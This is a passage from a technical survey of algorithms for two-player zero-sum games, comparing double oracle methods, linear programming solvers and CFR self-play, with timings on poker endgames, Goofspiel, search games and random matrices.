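| 8 | 0–7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The algorithm takes one iteration per number, although the equilibrium needs only one number for each player. The gap stays at 4 until the last iteration, so stopping early doesn't reduce it. A random start doesn't help much either, because the largest number in the restricted game can rise by at most one per iteration. On average, about a third of the numbers lie above the larger of two random starting numbers, so with 30 bits the expected number of iterations is at least 358 million.

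The game still has a short description. The players write their numbers one bit at a time, starting with the most significant bit, and neither sees what the other writes. The rules need to track only who is ahead and whether the lead can still turn out to be exactly one, as with 100 against 011, which takes at most five states per bit.

### Ties and the choice of representation

Best responses and restricted equilibria are always unique in the bigger-number game, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up the method there. Several of the other results depend on ties being broken unfavorably.

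| Game | Description | Smallest equilibrium support | What the exponential bound assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Compact, players see the state | 2ᵏ | Nothing, but it covers only nearly exact solutions |
| Bigger number | Compact, hidden moves | 1 | Random start |
| Bigger number, every win worth 1 | Compact, players see the state | 1 | Random start and the worst of the tied best responses |
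| General-sum game | Tree | 1 | Worst start and worst restricted equilibria |
| Zero-sum game | Tree | 2 | Worst start, worst restricted equilibria and worst best responses |

In the third game, every bigger number is an equally good response. The algorithm finishes almost at once if the oracle returns the largest number, but it again goes up slowly, one number at a time, if the oracle always returns the next one.

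Slow convergence on the zero-sum tree in the last row depends the most on unlucky choices of best response. Chance picks one of *k* situations, both players see which one, and each chooses a bit. The first situation is matching pennies. In each of the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays 1, so player 1 can always win by playing 1. In the slow run, player 2 keeps adding best responses that earn no more than the current strategy, but player 1 needs a different strategy to counter each one. This keeps the Nash gap at 2/*k* for at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ iterations. The construction fails if the algorithm adds a best response only when it strictly improves the player's payoff. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether that change guarantees a polynomial number of iterations on every zero-sum tree.

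In this tree, each player has two sequences in each of the *k* situations, so with *k* = 30 the sequence-form version has 120 sequences to add in total, while plain double oracle takes more than 500 million iterations in the bad run. The sequence-form version avoids the exponential bound because it can change the choice in one situation without adding a new plan for all the others.

Its guarantee is relative to the size of the tree, and some compact games have enormous trees. The bigger-number game with *k* bits has 4ᵏ leaves when written as a tree. The players observe nothing, so there are no situations to treat separately, and the sequence-form algorithm would also work up through the numbers one at a time. Even a bound on the number of iterations doesn't limit the work inside each one. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that a version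 of XDO that halves its error tolerance at every expansion can still need exponentially many samples.

Changing the mixture over the restricted strategies does not solve the problem in general. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, consider every rule that chooses this mixture from the restricted payoffs alone, including the restricted equilibrium and the uniform mixture. For each rule and each *N*, they construct an *N*-by-*N* game on which the method either fails or adds all *N* strategies, even if an equilibrium needs only one. They propose generating several candidate responses and adding the one that most reduces the smallest exploitability attainable within the restricted set. On their hard games, with enough candidates, the expected number of additions falls to about twice the support size plus two. Each addition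 then requires many more best-response computations, because the method must evaluate the candidates against the full game.

### What to expect in ordinary games

These results all concern games that researchers designed to be difficult. On the robot problems, with up to 328 sensor placements and a huge number of routes, double oracle needed 14 to 47 iterations and ran over ten times faster than the full linear program wherever the two could be compared. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of iterations usually produce strong play even in games too large to enumerate. One reason, according to *Contested Route Planning* (2025), is that routing and patrolling games on real-world road networks often have equilibria with few pure strategies, although the players have exponentially many to choose from.

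An exact run can be short only if the support is small, but the bigger-number game shows that small support is not enough. The best responses also have to lead quickly to the right strategies. In bidding games they may not, because the best response is often to outbid the opponent by the smallest possible amount, and the restricted game may then grow one bid at a time. Including a few high bids in the starting set can prevent this and takes little extra computation. In the bigger-number game, the run ends after one iteration if both players start from 7.

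No known formula predicts how many iterations a given game will need. The bounds on the game's value are a poor guide to the time remaining, because they may narrow steadily or stay unchanged until the algorithm adds the last missing strategy.

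## Choosing between a linear program and self-play

For a zero-sum game small enough to solve as a whole, the choice between a linear program and self-play depends mostly on the density of the payoff matrix (the number of nonzero payoffs per sequence) and the precision the user needs.

The density of the payoff matrix matters because a linear programming solver has to store every nonzero payoff, while CFR can often compute payoffs from the rules of the game. The matrix is extremely sparse if the players see everything, but most matrix games have a nonzero payoff in nearly every cell, and card games can come close to that.

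Each further digit of precision takes a barrier solver only a few more steps, but it can multiply the number of CFR rounds. A barrier step takes much more computation than a CFR round, so self-play usually has a usable strategy long before the solver finishes. The solver overtakes self-play at some smaller gap, and the choice in practice depends on whether the user needs a gap smaller than that.

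### Making a dense matrix sparse

In 2020 Zhang and Sandholm found a way to reduce the density before the solver starts. They write the payoff matrix as

*A* = *Â* + *UV*ᵀ,

where the three matrices on the right together have far fewer nonzero entries than *A*. Each column of *U*, paired with the matching column of *V*, describes a block in which every entry is a row number times a column number. *Â* holds whatever the blocks leave over, so the equation is exact and the game does not change.

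A simplified card game shows how much this can save. Each player can hold any of 1,024 hands, listed in order of strength, and the matrix has a 1 wherever the column player's hand is at least as strong as the row player's and a 0 elsewhere. The ones fill a triangle with 524,800 entries. The top right quarter of the matrix contains only ones, so one column of *U* and one column of *V*, each with 512 ones, can reproduce it. This replaces 262,144 numbers with 1,024. Two triangles remain, each half as wide as the original, and repeating the step on both takes another 1,024 numbers. After ten such levels only the diagonal is left, and its 1,024 entries go into *Â*. The total is 11,264 numbers, about 47 times fewer than the original 524,800. For *n* hands, the count is on the order of *n* log *n* instead of *n*².

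The singular value decomposition, the standard tool for compressing a matrix, does not help here because the triangle has full rank and its singular vectors are dense.

The factors enter the sequence-form program through a new vector of unknowns, *w*, with one entry for each column of *U*:

maximize *c*ᵀ*z* over *x* ≥ 0, *z* and *w*, subject to *Bx* = *b*, *U*ᵀ*x* = *w* and *C*ᵀ*z* ≤ *Â*ᵀ*x* + *Vw*.

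Substituting *U*ᵀ*x* for *w* gives back the original constraints. In the card game, each entry of *w* is the total weight of a group of neighbouring hands. The program computes each total once and reuses it in many constraints.

Finding even the best single block is NP-hard, so Zhang and Sandholm use a heuristic. It starts from a random row of the matrix and finds, for each column, the multiplier that would cancel the most entries. It then does the same for each row with the column multipliers fixed, and alternates until the number of remaining entries stops falling. After subtracting the block, it looks for another, and stops once failed attempts outnumber successful ones. The heuristic can miss a good factorization, but it never makes the matrix denser.

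### The timings of 2020

Zhang and Sandholm compared the commercial solver Gurobi with CFR on 13 games, running each method on one processor core. They ran simplex to full machine precision and barrier with its default settings but without crossover, and stopped both after 30 minutes. The CFR code was general-purpose and loaded the payoff matrix into memory. They tried four CFR variants, including CFR+ and discounted CFR, and reported the best for each game. The target was a Nash gap of 0.0001 after scaling the largest matrix entry to 1. Where CFR needed more than two hours, they estimated its time by extending its convergence curve as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Times are in seconds, and an asterisk marks the extrapolated ones.

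| Game | Nonzero payoffs | Target gap | Simplex | Barrier | Best CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 cards | 95,056 (31,522 factored) | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 1,823 |
| Battleship, 3 by 2, four shots | 1,201,284 | 0.0001 | over 1,800 | 17 | 86,284* |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 11,136 | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.39 | 51,857* |
| Goofspiel, 5 ranks | 1,574,400 | 1.74 | over 1,800 | 267 | 1,081 |
| Sheriff, up to 10,000 items | 2,020,101 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 53 | 7,912* |
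| Sheriff, up to 100 items | 2,020,151 | 0.0001 | 5.2 | 67 | 287 |
| Hold'em, last betting round | 53,585,621 (481,967 factored) | 0.00684 | 295 | over 1,800 | 11,893* |

The fastest linear programming method beat CFR on all 13 games, but for different reasons.

In Goofspiel, both players see all earlier bids, so very little is hidden and the payoff matrix has fewer nonzero entries than the players have sequences. With four ranks, the linear program is tiny and either Gurobi method solves it in under a second. The 14-hour figure for CFR is a poor estimate of how long self-play would take today, because it is extrapolated and all four variants predate predictive CFR+ and the newer discounting schedules.

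With five ranks, the players have 5.3 million sequences between them. Simplex ran out of time, probably because it had to pass through too many corners, while barrier finished in under five minutes. Zhang and Sandholm also tested a specialized sparse solver, which had reached the gap of 1.74 shown in the table after two hours. CFR only had to match that gap, a much easier target, and did so in 18 minutes. It was faster than simplex and the sparse solver, but it took four times as long as barrier and was far less precise.

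A gap of 1.74 is a little under 1 percent of the payoff range in five-rank Goofspiel. The largest matrix entry is only 1, but each entry includes the probability of the cards. The game has 120 equally likely prize orders, so on this scale a player can win or lose up to 120 over the whole game.

In the Sheriff game, a smuggler decides how many illegal items to carry, from 0 to *N*, and what bribe to offer. The sheriff sees only the bribe and either inspects the smuggler or lets them pass. A smuggler who passes scores the number of items minus the bribe. One caught with illegal items loses 2 points per item, and one inspected while carrying nothing gains 3 points. The smuggler has over a million combinations of load and bribe, but one equilibrium strategy uses only two. The smuggler offers no bribe, carries *N* items with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and otherwise carries nothing. This scores *N*/(*N*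 + 1) on average, whether or not the sheriff inspects. The sheriff can keep the smuggler's average score from exceeding this by inspecting with probability *N*/(3*N* + 3) after no bribe and 1/3 after any bribe.

Such a small support suits simplex, which was 13 to 74 times faster than barrier on the three versions tested. CFR took from 287 to 7,912 seconds on them, although all three have about two million nonzero payoffs, so matrix size alone does not predict CFR's running time. The target was also coarse for this game. With 10,000 items the largest payoff is 20,000 points, so a scaled gap of 0.0001 is 2 points in a game whose value is just under 1.

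The poker endgame is the dense case, with 54 million nonzero payoffs before factoring. The factors have 111 times fewer nonzeros, which made it practical to solve the game with simplex. The general CFR code multiplied by the full matrix in every round but could have used the factors too, so this result is stronger evidence for factoring than for linear programming.

### Poker endgames against specialized code

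In a second experiment, Zhang and Sandholm compared Gurobi with a version of discounted CFR written for no-limit poker. This version uses the order of the hands to evaluate all 1,326 of them together, which they estimate makes each iteration about 1,326 times faster. The test games were eight endgames that Libratus had played on the river, the last betting round, and one small endgame from the turn, the round before. CFR ran for as long as the fastest linear programming method had taken, including factoring time. Gaps are in big blinds, the standard unit for bets.

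| | River endgame 1 | River endgame 7 | Turn endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to factor the matrix | 145 s | 68 s | 244 s |
| Fastest method on the factored program | Simplex, 364 s | Simplex, 21 s | Barrier, 482 s |
| Its Nash gap | 0.000000068 | 0.00000018 | 0.0000033 |
| Gap of poker CFR after the same total time | 0.00021 | 0.00049 | 0.0000010 |
| Memory, linear program | 259 MB | 159 MB | 1,545 MB |
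| Memory, poker CFR | 572 MB | 389 MB | 133 MB |
| Simplex without factoring | 2,904 s, 5,569 MB | 81 s, 2,086 MB | over 3,600 s |

Factoring cut the number of nonzero payoffs by a factor of 52 to 80, again because of the triangular pattern in the matrix. The stronger hand wins a showdown, so for each line of betting the matrix contains a block that changes sign along its diagonal.

On all eight river endgames, simplex reached a gap 2,600 to 7,200 times smaller than poker CFR did in the same total time. Factoring did not always save time. On the smallest endgame, factoring took 68 seconds, and simplex alone would have finished eight seconds sooner than the two together. Factoring still reduced memory use thirteenfold.

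Poker CFR did better on the turn endgame, where its gap was a third of barrier's and it used a twelfth of the memory. This is partly because its author had optimized it for turn endgames. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it loses a factor of about 20 in time and memory on river endgames. Turn endgames also suit CFR because they contain a separate last betting round for every possible final card, which makes the linear program much larger. Simplex needed 54 minutes even after factoring.

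### A faster way to factor poker

The general heuristic searches for structure that a poker programmer already knows. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) uses that knowledge directly. On the river, the available bets do not depend on the players' cards, so every pair of hands has the same betting tree. One small table, *F*, gives the payoffs when a player folds, and another, *S*, the amount at stake in each showdown. For any pair of hands, the corresponding part of the payoff matrix is the pair's probability times (*F* + *S*) if the first player's hand is stronger, (*F* − *S*) if it is weaker, and *F* if they tie. The program therefore only has to compress the table of which hand beats which.

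Their more compact technique sorts the hands by strength and stores only the differences between one row of this table and the next. In the linear program, this becomes a running total, where each new unknown equals the previous one plus the weight of one more hand. For the triangle of 1,024 hands, the running total needs 4,095 nonzero entries, compared with 11,264 for the nested blocks.

Farina and Sandholm tested the idea on the same eight river endgames but with Libratus's full set of bet sizes, which gives payoff matrices with 51 to 479 million nonzeros. The general heuristic took between 12 minutes and two and a half hours on the five smaller endgames and ran out of memory on the other three. The new technique took less than a second on each endgame and reduced the number of nonzeros by a factor of 190 to 290. Gurobi then computed exact equilibrium strategies for all eight, taking between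 7 seconds and 3 hours 17 minutes. Without factoring, Gurobi ran out of memory on the third smallest endgame.

A linear program with fewer nonzeros can take longer to solve. On one endgame, the general heuristic reduced the nonzeros thirtyfold, yet Gurobi took 6 minutes to solve the factored program and 2.5 minutes to solve the original. On two other endgames, Gurobi stopped with numerical errors.

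The factors also speed up self-play, because CFR can multiply by them one after another instead of by the full matrix. Farina and Sandholm ran discounted CFR this way on a laptop GPU. In at most 5 to 6 seconds, including the factoring, it found strategies accurate enough to play against top professionals, which they took to mean an exploitability of 0.1 to 1 percent of the pot. Solving the slowest endgame exactly took about 2,000 times as long, though on a CPU.

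By this standard, the extra precision of simplex in the 2020 experiment has no value for playing poker. On river endgame 1, poker CFR had an exploitability of about 0.002 percent of the pot, 50 times lower than the stricter end of the range.

Exact solutions matter for other purposes. Some equilibrium refinements start from a corner of the linear program, which self-play does not provide. A linear program also allows further constraints on the strategy. Farina and Sandholm looked for the deterministic strategy that loses least against a perfect opponent by requiring every probability to be 0 or 1, which turns the problem into an integer program. On all eight endgames, some with fewer bet sizes, they found one that secures at least 98.26 percent of the value of the game. The computations took 10 minutes to 17 hours. A human player could learn such a strategy without having to randomize.

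Farina and Sandholm know of no practically important games other than poker with this structure, but related structure can appear elsewhere. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies matrix games in which chance removes some of each player's actions before every play, as when bad weather closes part of a patrol area. A strategy then needs a separate mixture for each set of available actions. With 11 actions per player and every set possible, each player has 11,264 pairs of a set and an action in it, so the full payoff matrix has about 127 million entries. The paper's learning method finds an approximate equilibrium without this matrix and stores it as a single weight per action. In the paper's experiments, the method scaled better than standard game solvers.

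Their analysis also leads to a much smaller linear program. If the two players' restrictions are independent, the expected payoff depends only on how often each player uses each action overall. Adding these 11 frequencies per player as unknowns replaces the 127 million payoffs with fewer than 23,000 nonzeros. This kind of rewriting is worth trying before concluding that a game is too dense for a linear program. The program still becomes too large as actions are added, because the number of sets doubles with each one. With 20 actions per player, it would need more than 10 million unknowns for each player's strategy.

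### Where self-play loses its lead

Random matrix games separate the effects of density and precision better than poker does, because every method has to handle the same dense table. In *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) timed self-play on such games at ever smaller gaps. They compared it with a hybrid that starts with self-play and finishes with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly solving linear approximations to them.

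The hybrid relies on the fact that finding an equilibrium is easy once its support is known. All actions in the support must then earn the same payoff and the probabilities must add up to 1, which is a system of linear equations. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run predictive regret matching, with totals reset at zero, until the Nash gap falls below a chosen threshold.
2. Shift each player's probabilities by a multiple of the current payoffs of the actions. After this shift, an equilibrium corresponds to a zero of a function that is linear as long as the support stays the same.
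3. Solve a linear system for the Newton step. Accept the step if it brings the function closer to zero, and otherwise adjust the damping and try again.
4. Convert the result back into probabilities, compute the gap, and repeat from step 3 if it is still too large.

Once the method is close enough to a solution, the error after each step is at most proportional to the square of the previous error, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. Each step takes a lot of computation, however, because a game with 400 rows and 800 columns gives a system of 1,200 equations.

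The table gives average times in seconds over ten games of that size. The payoffs came from either a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 or a standard normal distribution. Self-play means predictive regret matching with alternating updates and weights that grow with the square of the round number. The ranges for the hybrid cover two versions that set the damping differently.

| Nash gap | Self-play, uniform | Hybrid, uniform | Self-play, normal | Hybrid, normal |
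|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 | 0.38–0.39 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.29 | 3.5–3.6 | 0.37 | 4.0–4.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 | 4.3–5.8 | 4.9 | 5.1–5.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 22.0 | 4.3–5.9 | 19.8 | 5.1–5.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | Not reached | 4.3–5.9 | Not reached | 5.1–5.3 |

Self-play is more than ten times faster than the hybrid down to a gap of 10⁻⁶. The two are about equal at 10⁻⁸. Beyond that, the hybrid reaches smaller gaps with little extra computation, while self-play slows down sharply. With uniform payoffs, a gap of 10⁻⁴ is only 0.005 percent of the payoff range, so few applications would need a gap small enough for the hybrid to be faster.

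The crossover depends on the size of the game. On 100-by-100 matrices, the hybrid was already faster at 10⁻⁶, taking about 0.1 seconds against 0.4 or more. Its linear systems are much smaller at this size. Self-play took slightly longer to reach 10⁻¹⁰ than on the larger matrices, so its running time does not depend only on the number of payoffs.

These figures are the hybrid's best results, because Yang and colleagues tried four thresholds for switching to Newton's method and used the best one for each game size. On the 400-by-800 games with normal payoffs, one version took 5.1 seconds with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ but 34 seconds with 10⁻⁴ and 90 seconds with 10⁻⁶. Nobody has a rule for choosing the threshold in advance, so a user with only one game to solve could easily lose more time than the method saves.

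Random matrices are also unusually hard for self-play. On Kuhn poker and on three security games with 119 rows and about 900 to 1,100 columns, self-play's latest strategies quickly became very precise, leaving little for Newton's method to improve. Yang and colleagues describe the larger random games as ill-conditioned, meaning that strategies with a tiny gap can still be far from any equilibrium. A crossover measured on random matrices may therefore not apply to a patrol or pursuit problem, even one of similar size.

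Yang and colleagues argue that linear programs are impractical for large games, but their experiments do not include a linear programming solver. Their largest test has 320,000 payoffs and is far smaller than several of the linear programs Gurobi solved within seconds or minutes in 2020. An ordinary solver is the obvious first choice for solving a single matrix game of this size to ten correct digits.

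### A descent method between the two

*A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) compares its algorithm with a linear program. The algorithm minimizes the Nash gap directly. This gap is convex in a zero-sum game, so in theory the descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

In each iteration, the algorithm lists each player's best and nearly best responses to the opponent's current strategy. It then solves a small linear program that considers only these replies. The solution is a pair of strategies towards which the gap falls fastest, and the players move part of the way there. If the list includes every action, the small program is the full linear program and its solution is an exact equilibrium. If it includes only one reply per player, the method becomes a sequence of best responses. In practice,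 the fastest version listed the 100 best replies for each player.

With a target gap of 0.01 and payoffs between 0 and 1, this version was far faster than solving the full linear program, which Fasoulakis and colleagues left out of their tests on larger games. They used the standard solver in SciPy, a free Python library, with its tolerance also set to 0.01. The result does not show how the method would compare with a commercial solver such as Gurobi.

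The other competitor was optimistic gradient descent-ascent, in which each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves their payoff, corrected by a forecast of the next direction. The descent method was about as fast as this competitor, and faster in some cases, on games with up to thousands of actions per player. But optimistic gradient descent-ascent is a weak benchmark for self-play. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it took 12 to 16 times as long as predictive regret matching to reach a gap of 0.01 on 400-by-800 games, and 44 to 71 times as long to reach 0.0001. Fasoulakis and colleagues did not test any form of regret matching. They also report that their implementation occasionally gets stuck when the target gap is much smaller than 0.01, so it is not yet an alternative to linear programming for precise solutions.

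### Linear programming and CFR on the same GPU

As of early December 2026, no known published experiment runs a GPU linear programming solver and GPU CFR on the same games. Li and Huang, and Kim and Sandholm, compared their GPU programs only with other CFR code. Farina and Sandholm's river endgame experiments come closest, but they used Gurobi on a CPU to find an exact solution and CFR on a GPU to find a good approximation.

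The difference in speed between PDHG, the usual GPU method for linear programs, and CFR should be smaller than the difference between Gurobi and CFR in 2020. In a dense game, the payoff matrix makes up most of the constraint matrix, so a round of PDHG and a round of sequence-form CFR both consist mainly of two multiplications by the payoff matrix. The rounds should therefore take about equally long, and factoring the matrix should help both methods. The faster method would then be the one that needs fewer rounds.

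It is no longer clear whether linear programming or self-play is faster at high precision. PDHG with suitable restarts gains digits of accuracy at a constant rate, and so does the regret-matching rule of Zhang and colleagues under the conditions that Li and Huang found for matrix games. Both rates depend on the game, and nobody has measured them side by side.

For a program that has to choose a move during play, digits of precision beyond the first few don't matter. Li and Huang point out in *GPU-CFR* that such a program may have a few seconds for a tree with tens of millions of states. Self-play can return its current average whenever time runs out, while simplex and barrier methods usually have nothing useful to return at that point.

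## Deciding whether to build the game up step by step

Double oracle saves work only if an equilibrium needs few strategies and adding best responses finds them quickly. It is rarely possible to tell from a game's rules whether both conditions hold, so the choice depends on experiments with similar games and a short trial on the game itself.

### The experiments of 2014

Bošanský and colleagues compared their sequence-form double oracle algorithm with the full sequence-form linear program and with CFR. Every run used one thread of a 2.8 GHz processor and at most 10 GB of memory. The commercial solver CPLEX solved both the full and the restricted linear programs with its barrier method. The double oracle code used no game-specific knowledge, and its default strategy was to take the first legal action. The CFR code included none of the later improvements to the algorithm. It kept the whole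 game tree in memory, and its times exclude building the tree.

The experiments used three kinds of game. In the search game, an evader tries to cross a small graph while a defender moves two patrol units to intercept them. Neither player sees the other, but the evader leaves tracks that a patrol can find later. The evader can avoid leaving tracks by spending two turns on a move. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players do not see each other's marks and discover that a square is taken only by trying it. The poker games are variants of Leduc hold'em with different numbers of cards, raises and bet sizes.

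The table shows one setting of each game. The double oracle figures come from the policy that adds a best response for the player whose bound is further from the value of the restricted game. This was usually the fastest of the three policies.

| | Search game, 7 turns | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Poker, 4 raises and 2 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear program | 352 s | Out of memory | 278 s |
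| Double oracle | 21 s | 17,589 s | 183 s |
| Iterations | 209 | 591 | 267 |
| Share of all sequences added | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Share of time spent on best responses | 77% | 83% | 26% |
| Share of time spent on restricted linear programs | 9% | 12% | 60% |

In the search game, double oracle used 692 of the defender's 273,099 sequences, or 0.25 percent, and 13 percent of the evader's sequences, which were far fewer. On a second graph, where the patrols could move more freely, the full program took almost 100 seconds with six turns, while double oracle took under 3. With seven turns, the full program ran out of memory and double oracle took under 5 seconds.

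CFR quickly found a rough solution of the search game but then improved slowly. Its Nash gap was 0.066 after 200 seconds and still 0.0158 after an hour, in a game whose value is −1/3. This is weaker evidence against self-play now than it was in 2014, because predictive CFR+ was far more precise than the older rules on the pursuit game that Farina and colleagues tested. Nobody has published a rerun of the 2014 search games with the newer rules.

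The full linear program and CFR both ran out of memory on phantom tic-tac-toe, but CFR did so only because this implementation stored a tree of about a billion nodes. The players have roughly 5.7 million sequences between them, so the two numbers per sequence that CFR needs would fit in about 90 MB. Double oracle solved the game exactly in just under five hours, and in two hours when Bošanský and colleagues replaced the random move order with one that put promising squares first. Move order matters because it determines both the default strategy and which branches the best-response search examines first.

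### Support, depth and branching

The method suited poker less well because poker's equilibria use a larger share of the sequences, so the restricted game has to grow further. Solving each restricted linear program took only about 0.4 seconds on average, but over 267 iterations this added up to most of the algorithm's running time. The simplex method might have reduced this time, since it can restart from its previous solution, but the experiments used the barrier method throughout.

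Two series of poker games separate the effect of depth from that of branching. In the first, Bošanský and colleagues made the game deeper by allowing more raises. With four raises, the full program took 126 seconds and double oracle took 103. With five, the full program ran out of memory, while double oracle took only slightly longer than with four. In the second series, they kept two raises and increased the number of bet sizes from one to four. Double oracle was usually slower than the full program, and its running time also grew exponentially. It had the advantage only at four bet sizes, where each player has 685,125 sequences and the full program no longer fitted in memory.

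The equilibrium support shrank to about 2.5 percent of the sequences in both series, so support size does not explain this difference, and a small support is not enough to make double oracle fast. Bošanský and colleagues conjecture that the method suits games with long sequences of moves. In a deep game, a single best response can contribute several useful actions, one after another. In a shallow game with many options at each decision, the useful actions are alternatives, and the algorithm needs a separate iteration to add each one. Finding an equilibrium that mixes five bet sizes at one information set takes at least five best responses, because each response includes only one of those sizes.

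Bošanský and colleagues did not identify the exact conditions under which double oracle is faster, and they suggest studying matrix games first. Their memory results also depend on the 10 GB limit, because with more memory the full program could solve larger games before double oracle became the only option.

### Solving the restricted game by self-play

If the restricted linear programs take most of the time, self-play can replace them. XDO, which adds individual actions rather than sequences, uses CFR+ or a similar method to solve each restricted game to within a tolerance ε. It stops when neither player can gain more than ε in the full game.

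McAleer and colleagues prove that the number of iterations is at most the number of information sets, counting the game's end points as well. If each best response falls short of the true one by at most δ, the final strategies are an (ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium.

In Leduc hold'em, XDO reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations that ordinary double oracle needed. McAleer and colleagues compared XDO with CFR+ on a version of Leduc that has two identical copies of every action. XDO did better because it can leave out most of the copies, while CFR+ updates all of them. Its lead was smaller when it chose at random among equally good responses, since it then added more copies. XDO also beat CFR+ on Oshi-Zumo, a game in which players bid repeatedly to push a token off a board, but by a smaller margin.

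The cloned game favoured XDO, because copying every action raises the number of information sets from 9,457 to 468,517 without changing the strategic problem. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that the comparison counted only the states XDO visited while solving restricted games, and left out those it visited while computing best responses. In their own experiments, they count both.

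### How often to look for new actions

Tang and colleagues treat XDO as one of a family of methods called regret-minimizing double oracle. CFR runs on the restricted game, and after every *m* rounds the program computes best responses to the players' current average strategies. If these include new actions, the program adds them to the restricted game and restarts CFR from uniform play. It returns the average strategies since the last expansion, because earlier rounds lacked some of the actions.

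The main parameter to choose is *m*. If it is too small, the program spends most of its time computing best responses that add nothing new to the game. If it is too large, CFR computes a precise solution to a game that still lacks important actions.

The table gives the leading terms of the worst-case bounds that *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* states for the number of information sets visited. *S* is the number of information sets in the full game, *X* is the number in the final restricted game, *k* is the number of restricted games, *A* is the largest number of actions at an information set, and ε is the target error. ε₀ is XDO's starting tolerance.

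| Method | Rounds between best responses | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Online double oracle for trees | 1 | *k*²*X*³/ε² |
| XDO, if the tolerance halves at every expansion | About four times as many after each expansion | 4ᵏ*AX*³/ε₀² |
| Periodic double oracle | A constant chosen by the user | *kAX*³/ε² |
| AdaDO | √*A* · *X*/ε | *kAX*³/ε² |
| CFR on the full game | – | *AS*³/ε² |

The factor 4ᵏ arises because CFR's worst-case error falls as 1/√*T*, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many rounds. To reach an error of 0.001, XDO used 16 restricted games on Leduc, 17 on the cloned Leduc, 20 on a version of Kuhn poker with 58 information sets and 34 on Oshi-Zumo. Even 4¹⁶ is over four billion, yet XDO finished these runs, so the bound far exceeds the actual work.

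The exponential bound also depends on when the implementation halves the tolerance. McAleer and colleagues describe a rule that halves it only after the error in the full game has fallen below it. Under that rule, lowering the tolerance from 1 to 0.001 takes ten halvings, however often the restricted game grows. Tang and colleagues analysed the released code and report that it halves the tolerance after every restricted game. XDO users may want to check which rule their version follows.

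Periodic double oracle avoids the problem by fixing *m*. Using CFR+ as its inner solver and computing best responses every 50 rounds, it had much lower exploitability than plain CFR+ on the cloned Leduc from the start. On ordinary Leduc it had only a slight lead late in the run, and on Oshi-Zumo it led only in the later stages. The best interval varied from game to game.

Adaptive double oracle (AdaDO) instead calculates the interval from the size of the restricted game. For each restricted game, the bound includes a term of about *AX*³/(ε²*m*) for best responses and a term of *Xm* for rounds that CFR may run before the next check. The sum of these terms is smallest when they are equal, at *m* = √*A* · *X*/ε.

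This interval is far too long in practice. On a restricted game with 1,000 information sets and three actions at each, AdaDO with a target error of 0.001 would run for 1.7 million rounds between checks for new actions. The practical version multiplies the interval by a factor of at most 1, and also checks when exploitability has almost stopped falling. The user still has to tune the factor and the stopping tolerance.

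The bound also wrongly assumes that computing a best response means searching only the restricted game, when new actions can only come from the full game. If each search visits all *S* information sets, the same calculation makes the best interval longer by a factor of √(*S*/*X*).

In the experiments, AdaDO reached a lower exploitability than linear CFR (a discounted variant that weights each round by its number) on most games, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. A version that samples the restricted game needed 1.7 million node visits to reach an exploitability of 0.005 on the enlarged Kuhn poker, against 43 million for Monte Carlo CFR. Both needed about 0.7 million to reach 0.5, so the advantage appeared only at higher precision. The results of Monte Carlo CFR also varied widely between runs. Neither set of experiments included predictive CFR+ or the newer discounting schedules, so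 they don't show that these hybrids beat the best current self-play methods.

The bounds give a rough idea of how small the restricted game has to stay. AdaDO's bound is lower than CFR's if *kX*³ is less than *S*³, where *k* is the number of restricted games. *X* would have to be under 40 percent of *S* with 16 restricted games, as on Leduc, and under 31 percent with 34. Because this compares worst cases and leaves out part of the computation of best responses, a game close to the limit is a poor candidate.

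### The cost of starting again

Resetting CFR after each expansion discards the regret totals of actions that are still available. AdaDO can instead keep these totals and give new actions a small starting value. No theorem guarantees that this helps, but on the enlarged Kuhn poker it reduced the final exploitability by up to eight orders of magnitude. On several other games it made little difference.

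*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) shows how to give a new strategy the weight it would have earned had it been available from the first round. The method uses multiplicative weights, a learning rule that makes a strategy's probability grow exponentially with its total past payoff. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the new strategy's total is the number of rounds so far times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so one evaluation is enough and no rounds need replaying. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned weight 3, the next mixture is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). A uniform reset would play each with probability 1/3.

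On Kuhn poker, this method needed about 20 best responses to find a set of strategies that contained an almost exact equilibrium, while the uniform reset needed about 55. The full history can make play too concentrated, so Wang and colleagues also tested versions that reduce its influence. The best amount of reduction varied between games, and they chose it after seeing the results.

### When best responses have to be learned

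In games such as StarCraft and Stratego, even one exact best response is out of reach. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the double oracle loop but train each response with reinforcement learning:

1. Start with one policy per player, such as uniformly random play. A policy here is usually a neural network that chooses actions throughout the game.
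2. Play the policies against each other many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Compute a mixture over each player's policies from this table, for example an equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
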